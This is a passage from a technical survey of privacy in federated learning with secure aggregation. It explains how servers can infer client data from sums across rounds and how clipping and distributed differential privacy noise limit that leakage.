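The two analyses are largely compatible. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, provide the link. They considered an attacker who sees the average of n records and wants to know whether a particular record z is among them. If the entries of a record are independent, with means μⱼ and variances σⱼ², the leakage depends on the score

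m = (1/n) Σⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)²/σⱼ².

A record's score, m, is its squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations and divided by the number of records, n. The best attack has a separation of √m. For records with d entries, the average score is d/n. In the paper's main example, with 5,000 entries and 1,000 records, the average is 5, and the attacker would be right about 87% of the time for a record with that score.

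The same calculation applies to updates in a sum. A typical update is separated from the mean by about √(d/n), so two such updates on opposite sides are about 2√(d/n) apart, which matches the bound from Ngo and colleagues. The first term in the bound from Elkordy and colleagues is close to d*/(2n), which is half the average score if the updates vary in all d directions. Both results depend on the ratio of dimension to cohort size, although Elkordy and colleagues measured the average information and Ngo and colleagues measured the worst-case pair.

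The table compares the two measures for Gaussian updates that vary in every direction. For a typical pair (two updates drawn at random), the separation is about √(2d/n). The last column gives the error rate the server could achieve, whichever update the client sent, if the separation equaled the worst-case bound.

| Dimension | Other clients | Average information | Separation, typical pair | Separation, worst-case bound | Error rate at that bound |
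|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 89 | 1.2 nats | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 5.0 nats | 4.5 | 6.4 | 0.07% |
| 7,850 | 89 | 44 nats | 13 | 19 | practically zero |
| 7,850 | 31,400 | 0.13 nats | 0.7 | 1.0 | 31% |

In the second row, the sum reveals an average of only 5 nats about the update, while a client's data may contain millions of bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a photograph from nothing. But choosing between two equally likely candidates takes only one bit, so even for a typical pair, the server would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

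The average also hides differences between clients. In Azize and Basu's formula, a record twice as far from the mean has four times the leakage score. The extreme case is a client whose update has non-zero entries where everyone else's are zero. If three clients send (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 3), the sum is (1.5, 3), and its second entry comes entirely from the third client. In the earlier example of a model with a separate weight for each word, this happens when only one client types a given word. Elkordy and colleagues describe a similar counterexample and acknowledge that it rules out a general differential privacy guarantee. They argue that such cases are unlikely in practice, and a rare case adds little to an average.

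The ratio also implies that sums over smaller groups can reveal more about each client. In the grouped scheme that Meel and colleagues criticised, each partial sum covers N/g or 2N/g clients, where g is the number of segments in each update. With 100 clients and five segments, that is 20 or 40 clients. For d* = 1,000, the first term of the information bound would rise from 5 nats to between 13 and 26.

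### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that all clients' data come from the same distribution is often false in federated learning, where people type different things and hospitals treat different patients. Elkordy and colleagues tested uneven data by giving clients different shares of the CIFAR-10 classes and by dividing handwritten characters by writer. The estimated leakage still fell as the cohort grew, but the estimates were averages, so they don't show how exposed an unusual client would be.

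Elkordy and colleagues' proof needs another assumption about the gradients, one version of which requires the entries to be independent after a linear transformation removes the correlations between them. They justify this with theoretical models of training that require a smooth loss function, which excludes networks with ReLUs or max-pooling. The justification therefore doesn't cover some of the networks in their experiments, which use ReLUs.

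One experiment compared the information measure with the results of an actual attack. It applied the original 2019 version of gradient matching to sums of MNIST gradients, with 32 images per client. As the number of clients grew, the quality of the reconstructions fell at almost the same rate as the estimated information. Later attacks are considerably stronger, so this result is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular level of safety.

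Ngo and colleagues favour the attacker by assuming that the server knows both candidate updates exactly, although an update depends on all the client's data and on the random order of its batches. Each client in the ADULT test had about 300 records, so a server that knew only one of them could not calculate the client's update. The test therefore shows that the sum fails to hide a whole update from a server that already has it as a candidate, but not that the server could find out whether one person's record was in the data.

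The server also needs to simulate the other clients' updates. This was easy in the tests because every client had a random share of the same dataset, and the server could sample from the same distribution. The server's estimates would be less accurate if it had to use a public dataset that only resembles the clients' data. On the other hand, one round is the least a server could see, and it can usually collect more evidence in later rounds.

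Both models in these tests had a single layer, so the results are less certain for deep networks. The number of parameters may overstate the problem there, because updates can vary in far fewer directions. If all possible updates lie in the same d*-dimensional subspace, the same derivation gives a separation of at least 2√(d*/n) instead of 2√(d/n). But if one client's update can fall outside the subspace that contains everyone else's, the server can identify the difference perfectly, however many clients there are.

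### When a sum alone gives a formal guarantee

Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, three of the researchers behind the information bound, later studied whether a sum could satisfy differential privacy without added noise (*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, 2024). In their setting, the only randomness comes from how clients sample their data in FedSGD. They considered a server that tries to detect a change to one record in one client's data. Hiding such a change is weaker protection than hiding the client's whole update.

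Without added noise, the sum can provide meaningful differential privacy only if changing a record never takes its gradient outside the space spanned by the other gradients in the cohort. Suppose every other gradient has a zero in its last entry, but the new record's gradient does not. Whenever the client uses that record, the last entry of the sum is nonzero, which reveals the record's presence. A finite ε is then possible only if δ is at least as large as the chance that the client uses the record. For a client with 1,000 records and a batch of 32, that chance is 3.2%, much too high for a meaningful δ.

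Choosing batches at random does not make the sum differentially private, even when the sum shows no obvious sign of a particular record. The clients can choose their batches in only finitely many ways, so the sum has finitely many possible values. Changing a record generally changes those values, and a server that knew all the other records could in principle check which set contains the sum. There may be too many possibilities to check in practice, but differential privacy has to hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

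Zhang and colleagues did find a special case with a guarantee. Instead of picking a batch, each client takes the gradients of all its D records, scales down any that are longer than C, and adds them up with random Gaussian weights. The sum is then Gaussian too. If λᵢ is the smallest variance of client i's gradients in any direction, one round satisfies

ε = (2αBC²/D² + αC²/((α − 1)D)) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N − αC²/D).

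B sets the amount of randomness in the weights and plays the role of a batch size. This ε belongs to Rényi differential privacy, a variant with an extra parameter α > 1. Adding log(1/δ)/(α − 1) converts it to the ε in the earlier definition. Having more clients or more variation in every client's gradients makes the denominator larger and the guarantee stronger.

Every λᵢ has to be above zero, which is difficult because each client's gradients must then vary in every direction of the model's parameter space. The gradients of D records can span at most D directions, so each client would need at least 7,850 images for the single-layer digit model. A large neural network would require far more data than any phone holds.

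The ratio of dimension to the number of contributions also matters here. Limiting each gradient's length to C caps the sum of the variances across all d directions at C², so no λᵢ can exceed C²/d. The denominator can then be positive only if ND exceeds αd, so the clients together must hold more records than the model has parameters, even before the stricter requirement on each client is applied.

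Zhang and colleagues also proved a version for gradients that all lie in a smaller subspace, which is a more plausible assumption for large networks. This version requires enough variation only within that subspace. But to check this condition, a central server would have to examine every client's individual gradients, which secure aggregation prevents.

They concluded that clients almost always need to add calibrated noise to get a formal guarantee. They also tried adding noise only in the directions where the sum lacked enough randomness of its own. In a test on MNIST with 50 clients, the resulting model was less accurate than one trained using all the data in each step, with ordinary noise added in every direction. The random weights added noise of their own, and finding the unprotected directions took a lot of computation.

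Some recent biomedical systems rely on experiments instead. *FPLIER* (2026) uses secure aggregation without added noise and looks for settings that appear safe in tests. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a membership test in which the attacker checks how closely a donor's data fits released patterns computed from several institutions' data. Donors whose data helped produce the patterns tend to fit better. Such tests can expose a leak, but one attack's failure doesn't rule out a better attack.

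## What sums from many rounds reveal together

During training, a server usually receives hundreds of sums from overlapping cohorts, and it can combine them. Suppose clients A, B and C each hold one number, and a different pair takes part in each of three rounds. The server learns that

A + B = 5, B + C = 7, A + C = 6.

No single sum reveals a client's value. From the first sum alone, A and B could be 2 and 3, or 100 and −95. But the three sums add up to 18, which counts each client's value twice, so A + B + C = 9. Subtracting each sum from 9 gives C = 4, A = 2 and B = 3.

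Secure aggregation worked correctly in every round here, because it is meant only to hide everything except each round's sum. Security proofs for many rounds can have the same limit. Zhou proves that the secret shares in the two-server protocol reveal nothing beyond each round's sum, however many rounds there are, but the proof doesn't cover what the server can work out from the sums.

### The participation matrix

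The example can be written as a table with a row for each round and a column for each client, where 1 means the client took part.

| Round | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The ones and zeros form the participation matrix P. If X is the matrix of individual updates, with a row for each client and a column for each parameter, then the sums are

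S = PX.

The server has the summed updates S, and it normally also has the participation matrix P, because secure aggregation doesn't hide who takes part. If no column of P is a linear combination of the others, there is only one solution for the individual updates X. This requires at least as many rounds as clients. The size of the model makes no difference, because the same additions and subtractions work for every parameter.

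Even with as many rounds as clients, the server may be unable to isolate any client's update. For example, if four clients take part in the pairs A + B, B + C, C + D and D + A, raising A and C by some amount and lowering B and D by the same amount leaves all four sums unchanged. The server can sometimes isolate one client's update without solving for the rest. If A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the difference between the two sums is C.

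*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies a server that picks each cohort at random. It proves that if the cohort is a fixed share of N clients and the updates don't change, the server can recover every client's update from N rounds, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as N grows. In a simulation with 120 clients and 12 per round, the server could isolate an individual client after almost 120 rounds.

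A hospital consortium can easily train for more rounds than it has members, but a phone deployment can have far more phones than rounds. The Japanese Gboard model described earlier trained for 3,000 rounds across 8.5 million phones, so the server would have at most 3,000 equations per parameter for millions of unknowns. If two phones each took part only once, in the same round, no combination of sums could separate their updates.

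With the weighted averages described earlier, the server also receives the cohort's total number of examples. Each client's count stays the same unless its data changes, so the server can solve for these counts exactly even when the updates vary.

### Updates that change between rounds

A client's update varies between rounds because the shared model changes and the client shuffles its data. Suppose B's number rises from 3 to 3.4 in the second round. The sums are now 5, 7.4 and 6, and the same calculation gives A = 1.8, B = 3.2 and C = 4.2. The change in B's update has made the estimates for A and C wrong too.

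With more rounds than clients, the server can reduce these errors by least squares, which finds the updates that fit all the sums most closely:

X̂ = (PᵀP)⁻¹PᵀS.

The result estimates each client's average update over the rounds. Suppose that each client's value for some parameter varies independently around its average, with standard deviation σ. For N clients, random cohorts of K and R rounds, the error in a client's estimated average is roughly

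σ √( N / ((R − N)(1 − K/N)) ).

With 50 clients, 10 per round and 300 rounds, the error is about 0.5σ. With 200 clients and 40 per round over the same number of rounds, it is about 1.6σ, so the server would need more rounds to reach the same accuracy.

Late in training, the shared model changes little, which makes the updates more stable. To test least squares at this stage, So and colleagues used rounds 260 to 299 of training on MNIST, with 40 clients and 8 per round. The average squared error was 0.17% of the squared length of the client's model, or an error of about 4% in length. But this is the error in each client's whole model, which by then is close to the shared model the server already has, so an error of 4% could be larger than the update itself.

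### Recovering who took part

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) considers a server that has the sums but no record of who took part in each round. The server can still recover that record, called the participation matrix, if the updates stay the same across rounds.

The example shows how if we add a fourth round in which all three clients take part. For every parameter, the first three sums add up to twice the fourth, whatever the updates are. If the model has enough parameters, the server can discover this rule from the sums alone. The clients' attendance records must also satisfy it, because if A's update were 1 and the others were 0, the sums would equal A's record. Apart from all zeros, only three lists of zeros and ones fit the rule: 1011, 1101 and 0111. These are the records of A, B and C.

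The sums don't show which record belongs to which client. To match them, Lam and colleagues used participation counts, which federated learning systems may collect to check that training isn't draining phones' batteries. If the counts show that B took part in both of the first two rounds, and A and C in only one each, 1101 belongs to B. The server would need another count to tell A from C. The counts also narrow the search, which otherwise becomes impractical as the number of rounds grows.

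In tests on artificial data, each client had a 10% chance of joining each round, and the server knew how many rounds each client had joined out of every ten. Given enough rounds, the attack recovered the matrix exactly for up to 1,024 clients. It needed more rounds when more clients joined each one or when each count covered more rounds.

Lam and colleagues then simulated FedAvg with 100 clients, 200 rounds and a small network for CIFAR-10. The updates varied because clients took many local steps, and in some tests each client used a different 90% of its data each round. The attack recovered the full matrix in most settings. It did worst when clients with 64 images trained for one epoch in batches of 8 on changing data, recovering only 6% of the matrix. With four epochs, it recovered 97%. Lam and colleagues think shorter training made the clients' updates too similar to tell apart.

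More parameters help the server recover the matrix of which clients took part in each round from noisy updates, because a client's attendance is the same for every parameter. To estimate any one parameter's value more accurately, the server needs more rounds, not more parameters.

Once the server has separated the clients' updates, it can use the attacks on individual updates described earlier. In one test, each client had 64 images and trained for four epochs. The best reconstructed image scored 13.3 decibels when the attack used the sum of ten clients' updates, 16.0 when it used one client's actual update, and 18.6 when it used an update separated from the sums. The separated update probably did better than the actual one because it was an average over many rounds, which cancels some of the random variation.

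This attack's main weakness is that it assumes the server can keep the shared model fixed. Lam and colleagues describe an attacker who can read the server's data and has some influence over when the model changes. But FedAvg requires the server to send out the new average after each round, so a server that keeps sending the old model isn't honest-but-curious in the strict sense. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) objects on similar grounds to a related attack, in which the server must send the same client an unchanged model for hundreds of rounds. That is unrealistic if the server picks new clients at random each time.

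A client that took part twice could notice that the model hadn't changed, but some existing checks wouldn't detect this. In *Armadillo*, Ma and colleagues have each client send a short fingerprint of the model it received, so that a committee can exclude clients whose model differs from the majority's. This check detects a server that sends different models in the same round, but not one that sends every client the same old model.

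### Recovering one fact about each client

A server that follows the protocol can still succeed if it looks for something simpler than a whole update. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, asked which clients had a particular example in their training data. The server knows who took part in each round and has some data similar to the clients'. Their attack, PROLIN, works as follows:

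1. In each round, the server simulates updates from clients with and without the example, starting from the current shared model.
2. It trains a linear scoring rule to tell these updates apart. The rule multiplies each parameter's change by a weight and adds up the results.
3. It applies the rule to the real sum. Because the rule is linear, the score of the sum equals the sum of the clients' scores.
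4. It solves for each client's average score over all the rounds, giving more weight to rounds in which the rule works well.
5. It finds the most likely set of clients with the example, given these averages and the scores that it saw in its simulations.

Suppose an update scores about 1 if the client has the example and about 0 if not. If the scores for A + B, B + C and A + C are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.1, solving the equations gives 0.15 for A, 0.95 for B and −0.05 for C, so B probably has the example. The server has to recover only one number per client. If it instead recovered each client's full update, which had 62,006 parameters for the CIFAR-10 model in these tests, the errors in each parameter could add up.

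The tests used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Five of the 50 clients had the example, and 10 clients took part in each of the 300 rounds. Kerkouche and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the example with the share of clients with the example that the attack flagged. Flagging all 50 clients would score 18%.

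In one test, PROLIN reached 79% accuracy by round 120. An attack based on the work of Lam and colleagues, which first recovered whole updates, reached 83% at round 20 but then quickly became less accurate. In another test, PROLIN reached 86%. It needed roughly twice as many rounds as there were clients to give stable results.

These clients had very little data, in some tests only 25 images each. One image then makes up 4% of a client's dataset and can noticeably change its update. Detection became less accurate as the local datasets grew, and a single example also had less effect later in training.

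More clients made the attacks less accurate too. Kerkouche and colleagues also tried to identify clients that sabotage training by increasing the model's errors. The attack that recovers whole updates scored 100% with 50 clients, 69% with 100 and 21% with 200. PROLIN's score fell less. The least-squares formula predicts this pattern, because the number of rounds stayed at 300 as the number of clients grew.

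A server can rank clients by the quality of their data without examining their updates. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, did this using only which clients took part in each round and the shared model's accuracy on test data. Clients gain a point if their round improves the model more than the previous round did. They lose a point if the next round improves it more than theirs, and another if their round makes the model worse.

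For example, suppose A and B improve the model by 5 percentage points, then B and C by 3, then A and C by 4. The third round improved the model more than the second, so A and C each gain a point for the third round, and B and C each lose a point for the second. A ends with 1, C with 0 and B with −1. One such comparison is weak evidence, but Pejó and colleagues repeated it over 100 rounds with up to 100 clients, whose labels ranged from entirely random to entirely correct. The inferred order was positively correlated with the true order in all 12 settings, although it was less accurate with more clients.

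### Joining and leaving a consortium

A small group of institutions can avoid most of these attacks by having every member take part in every round. All the rows of P are then the same, and the server can learn only about the group as a whole. But if a member leaves, the server can compare the sums from before and after.

Comparing the sums from before and after a hospital leaves can reveal information about its patients even if the server can't recover the hospital's update exactly. If a membership test on the sum finds a patient's record before the hospital leaves but not afterwards, the record probably came from that hospital. The same reasoning applies in reverse when a hospital joins.

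*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in MELLODDY, a project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a shared model on trade secrets. The researchers wanted to prevent anyone from learning that a particular company had tested a particular compound, since that could reveal its business strategy. A membership test on one company's update was more than 90% accurate. Secure aggregation stopped the server from running the test on individual updates but could not prevent comparisons between different groups of companies.

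They recommended a legal rule that companies may join or leave only in groups. They also required all companies to stay connected during training, which let them remove the part of the protocol that handles dropouts. A company that drops out for one round creates the same opportunity for comparison as one that leaves.

MELLODDY also hid the sum from the server. The companies shared an additional secret mask that didn't cancel when the server added the updates, and only they could remove it. The server could therefore add the updates without learning their sum. The main remaining threats are the other companies, which do see the sum, and any server that obtains the mask from one of them.

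### Several sums of the same updates

Changes between rounds do not protect clients if the server can obtain several sums from the same round. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) proposes collecting such sums to enforce data licences. The owner of a text collection adds a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, to its documents and wants to know which clients trained on them without permission.

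For each client, the server requests five sums that include it and five that don't, each covering five randomly chosen other clients. Subtracting the average of the second set from the average of the first gives a noisy estimate of the client's update, because the other clients' updates cancel on average. The owner then checks whether adding this estimate to the shared model strengthens the watermark, and combines the results over five rounds.

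In the main tests, ten clients fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, and three of them used watermarked text. The method identified all three and flagged none of the others. It made no errors with up to 100 clients. With very uneven data, it found only 67% of the clients that used watermarked text, and with even more uneven data, it flagged 11% of those that didn't.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, a server with ten clients receives 100 sums in each round, all of the same ten updates. Sums over that many random groups almost certainly have only one solution, so the server could calculate every client's update exactly. Zhang and colleagues say that their method preserves the privacy of secure aggregation, but their proof limits only how much one client's estimate reveals about its update, and the server also receives the sums. The 2017 secure aggregation protocol produces only one sum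 each time it runs, which prevents this calculation unless clients agree to submit the same updates again. The same risk arises when a server requests sums over different groups to calculate rewards.

### Keeping clients in fixed groups

To prevent the server from isolating clients over many rounds, So and colleagues divide them into permanent groups whose members always take part together. With eight clients in four pairs, choosing two pairs per round gives six possible cohorts. The two clients in a pair have identical columns in P, so the server can at best recover the sum of their updates. Any schedule that guarantees the server can't recover a sum over fewer than T clients must use groups of this kind, as So and colleagues proved.

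Larger groups protect clients better, but a group can take part only when every member is available. If each phone is available 70% of the time, a group of three is complete 34% of the time, a group of six 12% and a group of 12 only 1.4%. With 120 phones divided into groups of 12, no group would be complete in about 87% of rounds, and the server would have to skip those rounds.

So and colleagues tested this with 120 clients, 12 per round, training a small network on CIFAR-10. In the uneven test, each client's private images all had the same label, and clients with certain labels were offline much more often than the rest. Picking randomly from the available clients therefore gave too little weight to images with those labels. Both "balanced random" and the group schedules give priority to clients that have taken part least often.

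| Schedule | Fewest clients the server can isolate | Possible cohorts | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | about 10¹⁶ | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Balanced random | 1 | about 10¹⁶ | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Groups of 3 | 3 | about 91,000 | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| Groups of 4 | 4 | 4,060 | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| Groups of 6 | 6 | 190 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Groups of 12 | 12 | 10 | 55.7% | 37.7% |

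Compared with balanced random selection, groups of up to six lost almost no accuracy on even data and up to about 1.5 percentage points on uneven data. The loss was larger on MNIST with uneven data, where groups of six reached 89.9% and balanced random selection reached 94.0%.

The guarantee is also fairly weak for small groups. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered many images from an average over only two or four clients, so a group of that size may hide which client an image came from but not the image itself. If a client is permanently replaced by another, the server can compare the group's sums before and after.

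### Random and anonymous participation

Random selection doesn't solve the problem, because random cohorts make the equations solvable. Random selection can help when clients also add noise. According to *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025), a client's total privacy loss then grows with the square root of the expected number of rounds in which it takes part. A malicious server may also be able to predict or influence a supposedly random selection, which *Lotto* (2024) is designed to prevent.

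Pejó and colleagues suggest hiding clients' identities by sending their messages through a network that shuffles the messages. This would stop the server from building the participation matrix directly, but the server might still reconstruct it if the updates were stable enough. In the four-round example, the server found all three attendance records, and therefore all three updates, without knowing the clients' identities. It needed the participation counts only to match the records to names.

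## Clipping and noise, and who adds the noise

Fixed groups stop the server from isolating one client, but they put no limit on what a group's sum reveals about its members. Adding random noise to the sum can set such a limit, provided clients also clip their updates. Without clipping, a client could send an update large enough to stand out above any fixed amount of noise. Who adds the noise determines whether it protects clients from the server as well as from outsiders, because a server that adds it has already seen the sum without noise.

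### What differential privacy promises

The earlier definition of differential privacy compared two possible updates from one client. Client-level differential privacy instead compares training with and without all of that client's data. Write M for the training procedure, D and D′ for two collections of data that differ by everything one client holds, and E again for any set of outcomes. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

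Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the client's data as without it. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the client's data was used can become at most 73% sure. The limit is 95% for ε = 3 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

The exceptions that δ allows can be severe. A procedure that published each client's entire dataset with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of clients.

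The guarantee holds against any method of analysis, even if the observer knows every other client's data. It doesn't hide what many clients have in common, so a keyboard model can still learn a new word that thousands of people type.

"Without" can mean that the client was absent or that it took part but contributed nothing. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) uses the second meaning for Google's keyboard models. That meaning also fits what the server sees, since the server knows who took part.

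A weaker version of the guarantee protects single examples instead of whole clients. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues rejected this for keyboards in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) because a person may type the same sensitive phrase many times. For hospitals, protecting single records may be the only practical choice. With five equally weighted hospitals, removing one can change the average by a fifth of the clipping bound, and noise large enough to hide that change would obscure much of what the others contributed.

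### Private federated averaging

The 2017 paper turned FedAvg into a differentially private algorithm. Each round works as follows:

1. The server includes each client in the cohort independently with probability q, so the cohort's size varies.
2. Each client trains on its own data. If its update Δ is longer than a fixed bound S, the client multiplies it by S/‖Δ‖. With S = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
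3. The server multiplies each clipped update by a weight between 0 and 1, adds them up and divides by a fixed number.
4. The server adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter of this average and applies the result to the model.
5. An accounting method updates the total privacy loss over all rounds so far.

In the FedAvg version, clients clip after every local batch, so the local model never moves further than S from where it started.

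The standard deviation of the noise is the noise multiplier z times the sensitivity, which is the most that one client can change the average. A larger z gives more privacy. Lowering the clipping bound S reduces the noise required but distorts more updates.

Clipping alone does almost nothing to stop the server from reconstructing data, because it changes an update's length but not its direction. In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, the server recovered the input by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient, and clipping leaves these ratios unchanged.

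### Weights and the denominator

Ordinary FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples, so a large client can move the average much further than a small one. Suppose 99 clients have 100 examples each and one has 9,900. The large client then has half the total weight, and the noise would have to hide a change about 50 times as large as it would if all clients had equal weight.

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues therefore cap the weights at

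wₖ = min(nₖ/ŵ, 1),

where ŵ is a chosen number of examples. With ŵ = 100, all 100 clients in this example have a weight of 1.

The denominator also affects sensitivity. Removing a client from a true average changes both the total and the number it is divided by, which can double the sensitivity compared with dividing by a fixed number. Suppose 99 clients send 1 and the last sends −1. The average is 0.98 with the last client and 1 without it, a change of 0.02. If the server always divides by 100, the results are 0.98 and 0.99, a change of 0.01.

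The fixed denominator is qW, the expected total weight of a cohort, where W is the total weight of all clients. This makes the sensitivity S/(qW). In the paper's tests, training worked as well with the fixed denominator as with the true one. Google's later keyboard systems give every phone the same weight and divide by the target cohort size, so the server doesn't need the phones' example counts to compute the average.

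### Adding up the privacy loss

Noise that hides a client in one round may not hide it over many, because the server can average the noise away, just as least squares averages out the variation between updates. A convenient measure of the total loss is ρ, from a version of the definition known as zero-concentrated differential privacy. With independent noise, each round that a client joins costs

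ρ = 1/(2z²),

and these costs add up. A noise multiplier of 1 costs 0.5 per round, and a multiplier of 7 costs about 0.01. For a given δ, ρ can be converted to ε. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, McMahan, Xu and Zhang convert ρ = 0.20 to ε = 3.93 and ρ = 0.94 to ε = 9.29.

Selecting clients at random reduces the privacy loss if the observer doesn't know who was selected. With a million clients, about 1,000 per round and z = 1, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues calculated an ε of 1.17 after one round and 1.39 after 10,000. With about 10,000 clients per round, ε was 8.49 after 10,000 rounds, because each client took part more often.

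They tested the algorithm on a next-word model trained on posts by 763,430 Reddit users. The model's accuracy was 17.62% without clipping or noise, and 17.49% with both, at ε = 4.6 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Matching the ordinary model took about 60 times as much computation, mostly because the private version needed 5,000 users per round instead of 100. A larger cohort reduces each user's effect on the average, so less noise is needed. With 100 users per round, the noise for z = 1 destroyed the model's accuracy. To save computation, they estimated the private model's accuracy from a run with 100 users per round but the smaller amount of noise needed for 5,000. They had found in another setting that cohorts of 100 and 1,250 gave almost identical results.

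The ε of 4.6 depends on keeping the cohorts secret. Over about 5,000 rounds, an average user took part 33 times. For an observer who knew which rounds those were, the privacy losses would add up to a ρ of about 16, or an ε of roughly 50. The server normally does know which rounds each user took part in. An ε that relies on secret random selection therefore applies to outsiders who see the model, and the ε for the server can be much larger, even if the server sees only noisy sums.

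### Three places to add the noise

Suppose 10,000 clients each hold one number, clipped to a maximum size of 1, and the aim is to hide any one client's number with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.

In central differential privacy, the server computes the exact sum and adds the noise once. Dividing by 10,000 leaves an error of 0.0001 in the mean. The published result is private, but the server has seen every client's number, or only the exact sum if the clients use secure aggregation.

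In local differential privacy, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 before sending its number. Independent noise partly cancels, so the total noise from 10,000 clients has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The error in the mean is 100/10,000 = 0.01, which is 100 times as large as in the central version. Matching the central version's error would take 100 million clients.

In distributed differential privacy, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and secure aggregation adds up the noisy numbers. The total noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 100 = 1, as in the central version. Each client's noise is far too small to hide the client's number, but the server never sees that number separately.

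| Version | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Error in the mean | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 1 | 0.0001 | exact updates, or their exact sum |
| Local | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | each noisy update |
| Distributed | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | only the noisy sum |

An error of 0.01 in every parameter adds up in a real model. With a million parameters, the noise in the average update would have a length of about 10 in the local version and 0.1 in the other two. The average of the clipped updates can have a length of at most 1, so local noise would swamp it.

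The distributed version depends on enough clients adding their share of the noise. If 36% of them drop out, or collude with the server and reveal their noise, the standard deviation of the remaining noise falls to 0.8. Clients can allow for this by each adding slightly more noise. If they expect at least 6,400 honest participants, a standard deviation of 0.0125 each is enough.

### Why masked sums need discrete noise

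Secure aggregation works on whole numbers modulo R, while ordinary Gaussian noise can take any real value. Clients could add Gaussian noise and then round, but the server's total would no longer depend only on the noisy sum. For example, two clients' noisy values of 0.4 and 0.4 give a total of 0 after rounding, while 0.8 and 0 give a total of 1, even though both pairs sum to 0.8. A privacy proof for the noisy sum therefore doesn't cover the total the server receives.

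Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, solve this by rounding first and then adding whole-number noise. Each client does the following:

1. It clips its update and scales it up, so that rounding will matter less.
2. It applies a random rotation that all clients share. This spreads the update evenly over its entries, so that no single entry is likely to become large enough to wrap around modulo R.
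3. It rounds each entry up or down at random, so that the result is right on average. For example, 3.2 becomes 4 with a probability of 20% and 3 otherwise. If rounding makes the update too long, the client tries again.
4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise, in which the probability of each whole number k is proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²).
5. It reduces the result modulo R and submits it to secure aggregation.

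The server reverses the rotation and scaling after it receives the sum.

The sum of two discrete Gaussians isn't exactly a discrete Gaussian, unlike with ordinary Gaussians, but Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is tiny. For two discrete Gaussians with σ² = 3, the probability of any total differs from that of a single discrete Gaussian by at most about one part in a trillion. In their experiments, 16 bits per parameter were enough to nearly match the accuracy of noise added centrally.

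### Noise that partly cancels over time

In plain FedAvg, the current model is the starting model plus the average update from every round, so the noise in those updates adds up too. If each round's noise is independent with a variance of 1, the total noise in the model has a variance of 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. Correlated noise reduces this build-up by subtracting part of the earlier noise in later rounds.

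Suppose the server adds z₁ in the first round and z₂ − z₁/2 in the second. The model then contains z₁/2 + z₂, which has a variance of 1.25 instead of 2. However, the second round reveals something about the noise that protected the first. To keep the same privacy for a client that joins only one round, the server has to raise the variance of z₁ and z₂ by a quarter. The model's noise has a variance of 1.25 after one round and 1.56 after two, compared with 1 and 2 for independent noise.

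In general, the server generates a matrix Z of independent noise, with one row per round, and adds C⁻¹Z to the sums. The matrix C determines how much of the earlier noise each round cancels. In the two-round example, the rows of C are (1, 0) and (½, 1). A client's effect on the released results depends on the columns of C for the rounds it joins. If a client joins both rounds, its two columns add up to (1, 1.5), and the extra noise needed to hide its contribution wipes out the whole gain. Correlated noise therefore works best when clients take part rarely and with long gaps between rounds.

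A server can't select phones uniformly at random, because they train only when idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Google's keyboard models use a family of methods called DP-FTRL, which suits phones because its privacy guarantee depends on how many times a phone takes part and how far apart those rounds are, not on secret selection. A timer on each phone enforces the gaps between rounds.

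For one production model, switching from tree aggregation, an older form of correlated noise, to a better-optimised matrix reduced ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged. But that matrix required Google to estimate the number of rounds and the gaps in advance, and it used a lot of memory. McMahan, Xu and Zhang developed BLT, a version that summarises past noise in about four running totals, each the size of the model. It works for any number of rounds and is less sensitive to errors in the estimated gaps.

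### Google's keyboard models

In February 2022, Google released its first production model with a formal privacy guarantee, a Spanish next-word model with ρ = 0.81, according to Zhang and colleagues' 2023 account of Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more than twenty such models, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. Most used 6,500 phones per training round and a noise multiplier of 7.

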